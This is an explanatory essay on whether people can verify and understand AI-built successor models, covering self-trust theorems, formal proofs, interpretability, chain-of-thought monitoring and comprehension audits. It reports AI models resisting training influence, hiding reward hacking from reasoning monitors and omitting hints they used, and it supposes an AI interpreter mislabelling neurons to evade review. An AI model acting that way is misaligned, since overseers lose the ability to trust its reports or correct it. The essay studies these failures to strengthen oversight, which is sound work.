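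Simply telling an agent to trust itself causes a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that someone should press a certain button at some time. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. Either outcome satisfies its goal, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the button never gets pressed.

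### Ways around the obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite sequence of theories in which each one can trust the next, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. This works for properties that a computer can check up to any given moment, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". Many safety properties have this form, but someone has to define "destroy the world" precisely enough for a computer to check.

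Another approach replaces certainty with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The central requirement is that no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from these prices.

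If today's prices persistently differed from tomorrow's likely prices, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. The algorithm therefore comes to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, if it assumes it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement a probability of about 90% or more. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this trust has to rely on a slightly imprecise value for the later probability. Otherwise it would fail on statements such as "the algorithm will later give this statement a probability below 50%", which become false when the algorithm gives them a high probability.

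This is an advance on an agent that cannot trust itself at all, but the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The guarantees also cover only that algorithm's later beliefs, while a redesigned successor might use another algorithm or pursue another goal. Using probabilities doesn't remove every paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system based on probabilities could put off pressing the button in almost the same way.

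*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility, whose reasoning is not subject to Löb's theorem. In the simplest result, an agent chooses in advance how it will respond to every possible observation. If its success depends only on its outward behaviour, it has no reason to modify itself later, because it could have included the modified behaviour in its original plan. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no real agent can work out its whole future in a single calculation. They write that such theorems are still a long way from yielding significant practical advice.

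The obstacle may matter less for human oversight than it first appears. It arises when an agent has to approve its successor's general reasoning, but people could keep a proof checker outside the system and never let the system rewrite it. In the design that Fallenstein and Soares use, an untrusted part proposes an action with a proof that it is at least as good as a safe default, such as doing nothing. The checker verifies the proof, and if it finds a mistake, the agent takes the default action. As long as the checker stays the same, people can replace the untrusted part as often as they like without trusting its reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

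### What no procedure can decide

A second group of theorems concerns whether people could inspect a finished program and tell if it is safe. The American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The argument depends on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A perfect harm detector would correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever harm anyone. For any program *P*, an engineer could write another that first runs *P* in a sealed simulation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. This new program causes harm if and only if *P* stops, so the detector could be used to solve the halting problem. Since that is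 impossible, no such detector can exist.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; revised journal version, 2021) applied this kind of reasoning to AI. It assumed that a superintelligence would contain a program that could run any other program, on inputs that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require people to simulate that program in advance and find out whether it would cause harm, which the paper concluded was infeasible in both theory and practice.

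The theorem is correct, but it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. People can tell, without a general solution to the halting problem, that a program that only counts down from ten to zero will halt. Like Yampolskiy's argument about complete explanations, the theorem doesn't prevent people from answering particular questions about particular systems.

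Designers can also restrict themselves to programs that come with proofs. A programming language that lets a loop run only a fixed number of times produces programs that always stop. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code", in which whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it obeys the user's safety rules. The user runs a simple checker and rejects any program without a valid proof. This rejects some safe programs, but the user never has to solve the halting problem. The supplier, which could be an AI system designing its successor, does the difficult work of finding a proof.

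Rice's theorem leaves open the practical question of whether powerful AI systems could come with useful proofs. People can already prove some things about small neural networks. One method, which doesn't require knowing what the weights are for, feeds a range of values through the network instead of a single number. For instance, if *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, then 2*x* − *y* lies between −1 and 2, and this covers every allowed input at once.

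But the ranges can become too wide to be useful. If a later layer subtracts *x* from another copy of *x*, the true result is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies separately gives a range from −1 to 1. This overestimate can grow over many layers. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a more exact method to prove properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that the network's output stayed within a limit when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern language model.

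### A proof that nobody had to understand

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far checking can now go without understanding. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a particular function and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

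Alpöge said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A mathematician who read 100 pages every working day would need about ten years to finish. One independent program checked the complete proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

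The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the day after its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence: experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

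Two of those checkers came with formal proofs that they could not accept a false proof if the standard axioms of set theory are sound. Mathematicians can accept a checked proof without trusting Claude or understanding its ideas, as long as they trust small programs that many people can examine and axioms they already use.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted it. Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true well before they could give a readable explanation of why. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had begun a guide for human readers with the help of several AI systems, but its 265-page second version,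 dated November 22, still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove in full.

They did have to understand the hypothesis. If Mathlib had defined the function wrongly, the checkers could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. But the statement was short, and number theorists had agreed on its meaning for more than a century.

### Stating the right property

Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe. The requirement that a program never delete a file without permission is fairly easy to express formally, but the requirement that it never mislead its users is much harder, because a true sentence can mislead one person and inform another. In slides on formal methods for AI, Kumar (2017) called proofs premature because specifications for AI were still unclear.

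A proof about the physical world also needs an accurate model of it. Consider a warehouse cart that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes whenever a person is 0.6 metres ahead. If the brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.5 metres

An engineer can prove from these figures that the cart will never hit someone who is standing still. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the cart only half as quickly, so it would need a full metre to stop and would hit the person. The proof would be valid but based on a wrong model of the floor.

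In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed organising such work around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm. They argue that above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety to a high standard, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do.

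The guarantee depends on how complete the model is. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, proving that the chance of harm within the model is one in a million guarantees only that the total risk is at most about 1%. Critics of the proposal, including Andrew Dickson in 2024, object that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to obtain strong guarantees about powerful AI. Bill Hibbard had earlier objected, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that AI's recent successes had come from moving away from logic and towards statistical learning.

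Supporters can reply that a model may be cautious without being complete. The engineer could assume only that the brakes slow the cart by at least 1 metre per second every second. The cart would then have to start braking 2 metres from a person, and the proof would hold on both wet and dry floors. The cart would stop more often, which may be acceptable. But nobody knows how to describe, even cautiously, all the relevant effects of a general-purpose assistant that writes code, sends messages and advises people.

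Later work has focused on narrower problems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme originally directed by Dalrymple, to develop mathematical models and proofs for AI in particular fields, such as managing electricity grids. AI systems that can write long proofs should make such projects cheaper. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that they can write such proofs once people have supplied an exact statement, but it offers little help with writing the statement.

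It may be easier to specify the barrier around an AI system than the system itself. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof took around 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Later proofs covered the core's ability to keep programs apart. If the hardware works as assumed and engineers set up the permissions correctly, such a core can stop an AI agent of any design from reading another program's memory, but not from persuading an employee to copy the data for it.

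## What interpretability would have to deliver

A proof needs an exact statement of what a system must never do, and nobody has written one for honesty. Interpretability research, which tries to understand the mechanisms inside trained networks, might not need one. A doctor can recognise a tumour on a scan without an exact definition of health, and someone who understood a network's mechanisms might similarly recognise deception without an exact definition of honesty.

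When people design a network, such reading adds to what they already know about it. When an AI system designs the network, reading might have to replace that knowledge. Suppose an AI system spends a month designing and training a successor. It connects the layers in a new way, writes most of the training data, and delivers a network that does well on every test. The company has the weights and a recipe that nobody followed, and the next successor will be ready in another month. To tell the company whether this one is safe to use, interpretability methods would have to:

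- carry over to new architectures, because the AI designer may have changed the parts that existing tools read
- cover enough of the network that they miss nothing important
- report what the network actually does, and not just a plausible account of it
- keep pace with releases, so that the answer arrives before the next successor does
- stay checkable by people, because at that speed AI would have to do most of the reading

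Finding a fault requires understanding much less of a network than ruling one out. A tool that can interpret a tenth of a network might reveal that a successor lies, but it couldn't show that the successor never lies.

### Neurons and features

A neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs a single number, its activation. In early studies, researchers tried to find out what a neuron does by running many texts or pictures through the network and looking at the ones that produced the highest activations. This worked poorly. One neuron in Inception v1, an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding, because many responded to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things.

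The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts if "cat" activates only the first, "car" activates only the second, and "Sunday" activates both at 0.7. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, because "cat" and "car" each present at 0.7 would produce the same activations as "Sunday".

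A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It turns the activations into a long list of "features", most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from the list. Its training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets the price of using features. If both neurons in the example read 0.7, the autoencoder could rebuild them from "cat" and "car" at 0.7 each, for a total strength of 1.4, or from "Sunday" alone at a strength of 1. Both versions fit perfectly, so training favours Sunday. In 2023, Anthropic reported that different models had largely the same features, and that switching a feature on changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways.

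Sparse autoencoders have since lost some of their appeal. Researchers have to train a new one for each model, and the activations it reconstructs never exactly match the originals. Autoencoders can also score well on common measures of interpretability when applied to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted effort away from them after simpler detectors did better at recognising harmful requests.

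### Tracing a single answer

A list of features doesn't show how the network uses them. Circuit tracing tries to follow the steps from a question to an answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". They traced the answer as follows:

1. They replaced the parts of the model that are hard to read with a stand-in made of readable features.
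2. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. They dropped the features that made little difference and grouped similar ones, which left a diagram.
4. They changed some of the features inside the original model to see whether its answer changed as the diagram predicted.

In the diagram, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A second path ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identified the state as a step toward naming the city, because a merely plausible explanation would not have predicted the new answer.

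Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of how the model handled about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those accounts left out much of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand what the model did with a prompt only tens of words long.

### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups returned to using neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's activity as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders do. The researchers could therefore trace circuits through the neurons without first training a second network.

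The boldest claim came in October, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers had misread the early evidence. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata now thinks this was nothing unusual. In this view, much of what looks like random mixing is a neuron branching out from what it first detected. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

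Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation researchers count and on what they accept as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to steam engines could be counted as having one job or two.

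Anthropic's series *Returning to the Neuron Basis* supports part of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that the first part of the series found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could stand for cats in one sentence and cars in another without contributing both together.

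Shone and Dunlap then tried using neurons for safety work. They chose neurons by reading what activated them and what they added to the output, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a detector trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

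All this makes the parts of a network look more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. But someone could know every bank employee's job and still not know whether the bank was laundering money, because that depends on what the employees do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the anonymous researcher inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons work together in 23 open models. The test keeps only the most active neurons for each token (a word or part of one), sets the rest to zero, and finds how few it can keep without raising the model's loss by more than 2.9%.

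In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons per token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many, roughly 290,000 compared with 14,000, going by the models' published sizes. Many of them may do routine work such as grammar, which a person looking for deception could ignore, but only with some way of knowing which neurons those were.

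### New designs and missing pieces

These results give mixed evidence on whether interpretability methods would carry over to a machine-made design. Cammarata reports similar findings for ordinary models and for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parts for each token. But Shone and Dunlap's way of reading a neuron relies on each neuron adding a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a running total. If an AI designed a model without that structure, researchers would need new tools.

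A change of architecture can also make a network easier to interpret. When Cammarata first studied Inception v1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Engineers later made improvements to help deep layers learn, which unintentionally raised the share to 99–100% with no change in the network's size or data. An AI system that redesigned a network for performance alone could just as easily make it harder to interpret by accident, and the people working with it might not notice until they tried to interpret the network.

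Coverage is further off. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% that nobody understands yet amount to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. A catalogue of neurons also leaves out attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. Nobody knows how small a part of a network could contain a dangerous tendency, so nobody can say how much coverage would be enough.

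Methods that read neurons have done better at revealing what tests miss. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge and then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped them see how. A developer who relied only on the questions would have thought the knowledge was gone.

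They also compared neurons in retrained models with the same neurons before retraining, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the retrained models. One test case was subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that look harmless. If a successor starts from its predecessor's weights, this comparison might catch a trait that nobody could have spotted in the data. A successor that starts from random weights or has a new architecture would have no matching neurons to compare.

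### AI that interprets AI

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described interpretability as a race to succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. People cannot do the work fast enough by hand. At one minute each, labeling the poles in Qwen3-32B, a single mid-sized open model, would take one person about 55,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work.

So researchers have handed much of the reading to AI. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose some of theirs. That largely solves the problem of pace, but people then have to know whether the descriptions are right.

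A description of what a neuron responds to is easier to check than to write. Tigges and colleagues test theirs by prediction. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, someone who has read only the description should be able to pick out the passages that activate it, estimate how strongly each one does, and write new passages that activate it too. A person can repeat these tests on a random sample of descriptions. If all 300 descriptions in a sample pass, the error rate is probably below 1%.

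Random sampling protects against honest mistakes but does little against sabotage. Suppose the AI interpreter mislabels ten poles out of 3.3 million to conceal one mechanism. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes any of the ten is about 300 × 10 ÷ 3,300,000, or less than one in a thousand. People would do better to check the neurons that most affect honesty or obedience, provided that they choose these themselves by measuring what happens when they switch neurons off. They could also use a second interpreter, though AI checkers tend to make the same errors. If the model that designed the successor also interprets it, the interpretation is not an independent check on the designer's own account.

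### Reading the chain of thought

Models that reason before answering offer a second source of information, their written reasoning, which takes much less work to examine. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains why they write it down. A model can do only so much computation in a single step, so to solve a harder problem it writes an intermediate result, reads it back in as input, and continues from there. These notes are its chain of thought, and anyone with access can read them.

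In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper recommends monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but describes this as an opportunity that might not last. It acknowledges that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and asks developers to consider how each design decision affects what monitors can see.

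The notes a model writes as it reasons can reveal motives that are hard to find in its neurons. OpenAI describes an internal model that, during reinforcement learning, sometimes reasoned about how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked for its outputs to be left out of training. This would be especially useful for anyone supervising AI-built successors to know, and they could learn it by reading the model's notes in plain English.

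Reading a model's chain of thought meets several of the requirements better than analyzing its neurons does. It works for any architecture that writes out its reasoning, it takes little time, and a person can check a monitor's conclusion against the same text. But the text may not match the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, it reached 95 by two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

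That was an explanation after the fact. Notes that a model needs to reach its answer should be more reliable, but they can leave things out too. In another 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Those questions were easy enough that the model didn't need to write the hint down. A long plan to sabotage a training run would be harder to carry out without notes. Brodsky (2026) reports research in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, which is when people would depend on monitoring most.

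Models could in principle learn to write an innocent chain of thought while reasoning about something else. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote there, even when asked. In October, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. It had controlled its reasoning better than any later model, but nobody had known because the test for this didn't exist when Google released the model.

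### Training on the reasoning itself

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less informative by training on it. In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimated this effect from an existing small run that put direct training pressure on the reasoning. Google measured reward hacking, taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly.

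During the run, talk of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while traits associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those traits track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted mentions of cheating would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

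In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall. This was one small run, and it produced no released model. The result is still worrying for automated research, because an AI system that writes a training program could put the same pressure on the reasoning, and the first visible effect would be that the model seemed better behaved.

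Ordinary progress may also make chains of thought less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two warning signs: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. The first rises as models get better at predicting text, and some changes of architecture raise it further. Reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models can raise the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. AI-built successors would probably combine all of these causes, since an AI designer could change the architecture and would likely write much of the training data.

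draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading developer to publish how its models' ability to work without written reasoning changes as they get better at prediction, as OpenAI has done. That would at least show how quickly the notes are becoming optional.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. In information theory, that quantity is

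information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty after reading the reasoning

A reader who has no idea whether a model's code will cheat puts the chance at 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning always leaves the reader 90% sure one way or the other, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits of information.

The method uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. It improved the reasoning of three models in which researchers had deliberately degraded it, in one case by training against a monitor. The result is promising, but someone could predict what a model will do from its reasoning without learning why. A successor that wrote "I will now delete the logs" would score well even if it didn't say why it was deleting them.

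### Reasoning in numbers

A model could also reason without words. Before it writes each token, it computes a list of thousands of numbers and uses it to pick one token from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, the token carries at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). A list of 5,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 80,000 bits. Feeding the list into the next step, instead of the token, would let the model pass on far more information. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model to reason this way. People call such reasoning "neuralese", and no one can read it as they would read a sentence.

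At least one leading model is a step in this direction. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra would show less of its reasoning. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) explains that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer, which runs some layers several times before producing each token. This saves computing power, but part of the reasoning never appears in words.

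Looping inside a step hides less of a model's reasoning than passing numbers from one step to the next. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 sequential layers of computation. A model that can do 100 per token has to write at least ten tokens. If looping raises that to 200, it still has to write at least five. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023, so Astra must still write down much of its work on hard problems. But training matters too, because a better-trained model can do more with each layer. Pachocki also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

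Several critics quoted by Kahn worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique, which could make the reasoning of later models completely opaque. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 warning, which asked developers to report changes like this one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, covers monitorability at length, including an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute and tests of whether Astra can evade a monitor. But the public first heard of the looping from an anonymous source. Developers seldom publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how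 many other leading models do the same.

### Building readable systems from the start

People could build only systems they can understand, instead of learning to interpret whatever training produces. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in 2019 for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. Rudin argued that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could fully replace it. If the explanation is right in 90% of cases, it misleads people in the other 10%, and they can't tell which cases those are.

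Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. Courts in some American states use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can use more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three or four rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate.

That argument is persuasive for data in tables with meaningful columns. It is much weaker for language, where nobody has found a short list of rules that can write a program or hold a conversation. A network that does these things has to store a great deal about the world, as Lillicrap and Kording argued, and so would a readable version of it.

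In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far readability could go in a language model. They trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so a person could follow them. In one task, the model had to close a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The researchers could follow the whole process:

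1. Two neurons in an early layer registered that a quotation mark had appeared and whether it was single or double.
2. A later attention step looked back to the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text.
3. The model put out the matching mark.

On a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. This is close to full mechanistic understanding of a small skill. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and they were far less capable than the leading models of the time.

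### Requiring readable successors

A developer could already impose some conditions on an AI system that designs its successor. It could require that the successor reason in words, not pass lists of numbers from one step to the next, and stay below a fixed depth, and that training not penalize the content of the chain of thought. These conditions apply to the design and training process, so an engineer can check them in the code without understanding the trained network. The developer would give up whatever efficiency the forbidden designs would have brought, which in Astra's case was apparently enough to tempt OpenAI. It would preserve the conditions that make the successor's reasoning readable, but would have no guarantee that the written reasoning matched the actual reasoning.

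Requiring the weights to be readable would cost far more. If an ordinary model costs $100 million to train, a sparse model of equal ability would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion at the ratio Gao and colleagues measured, and each answer would also cost more. No company would accept that for a general product, but a company could still build a small sparse model to study an unfamiliar idea before using it at full scale. People would then learn how the idea works in the small model, but they wouldn't know whether it works the same way in the large one.

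Between these extremes, a developer could score each candidate design for readability, for example by how well short descriptions predict its neurons' activations. The searches for learning algorithms showed that restricting the form of the answer can work well, but a score doesn't restrict the form, and a search can exploit it. Suppose an AI designer produces 1,000 candidates, of which ten are readable, and the test passes all ten but also 5% of the others. About 60 candidates pass, and about 50 of those are unreadable. If the designer also learns from the scores, it may get better at producing designs that pass without being readable, much as the model in Google's run learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

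The developer can reduce this danger by keeping the readability tests away from the designer, changing them often, and having people trace a few decisions in each finalist design. It could also use readability to choose between designs that perform about equally well. That might require giving up very little, since the changes that made Inception v1 readable were improvements in their own right.

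A stricter rule would require that people be able to explain any decision the successor makes. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which people designed, would have failed this rule on about three prompts in four, given the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported for circuit tracing.

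## Rules and audits that would require human understanding

People could insist on understanding the design of an AI-built successor before it goes into use, even if nobody can explain every decision it makes. Scientists from China and the West proposed part of such a rule in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. They said in a joint statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The proposed ban also covered creating new systems of similar or greater ability, which would include designing a successor.

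### What approval is worth

The value of approval depends on what the approver knows. Suppose that 5% of the changes AI agents propose contain a serious fault.

- A manager who approves everything lets through the same 5%.
- A manager who rejects one change in ten at random throws out good and bad changes alike, so 5% of the approved changes are still faulty.
- A reviewer who rejects 80% of the faulty changes and only 5% of the sound ones brings the share down to about 1.1%.

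Approval improves the result only if the approver is more likely to reject a faulty change than a sound one. A manager who looks only at automated test results can meet that condition, but a program that blocked any change that failed a test would do just as well.

Requiring a person to approve AI-written work slows the process and makes somebody answerable for the decision, even if that person doesn't understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in calling such approval meaningless, though it doesn't help anyone find faults. The Beijing statement's demand for human "assistance" is more promising, since people who do part of a job usually learn something about it, but the statement did not specify how large the part should be.

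In a 2026 position paper, *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin and colleagues tried to say how much people need to know. As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, automation reduces human oversight until people's understanding falls below a critical level, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", and oversight becomes meaningless. Lin and colleagues propose that people be tested periodically while working without AI help, and that institutions step in when people fall short.

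The reviewer in the example helps at any level better than chance, so there may be no single point at which oversight suddenly stops being useful. A rule still has to set a threshold. Lin and colleagues did not work out what that threshold should be for a company building the most advanced models, or which work should stop when staff fall below it.

### An oral examination for engineers

Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 to try to fill that gap. Each audit examines the people responsible for a "contribution", such as a new dataset, a change to the training recipe or a finished experiment. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much AI did.

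1. Auditors with expert knowledge spend time inside the company learning its systems, then follow its code, experiments and planned releases.
2. They select contributions, some at random and others because the work is important or shows warning signs, such as a sharp rise in output with little review.
3. They study the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team.
4. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has no time to learn what it should already have known. If the meeting doesn't take place by the deadline, the work goes on hold.
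5. They question the contributors, for ninety minutes at most in the paper's example. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers, and they have to disclose anything they learned after finishing it.
6. They grade the team's understanding and write a report. The team can ask for corrections and appeal to a review board.

Nobody has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one contributor must be able to answer. The required depth varies:

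| Depth required | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and why people made each decision |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| No more than the rest of the industry has | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

A fictional case in the paper shows why auditors need to ask follow-up questions. In it, a team has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every change, and the usual indicators looked healthy. The team's leader describes the design well and gives a good reason for ranking the models by one combined score.

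The auditor then asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the leader answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program replaces each missing score with the median of the finished runs. A run that stopped early could therefore have ranked above runs that finished, and nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, and the program may not pass on any more models until the team finds out whether it has.

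In a second fictional case, an engineer dismissed a strange test result for a poor reason, but could describe what had happened and recognised that the reason was weak when questioned. That team passes, with advice to be more careful. Passing such teams gives staff less reason to hide mistakes, but a pass therefore doesn't certify that the work is sound.

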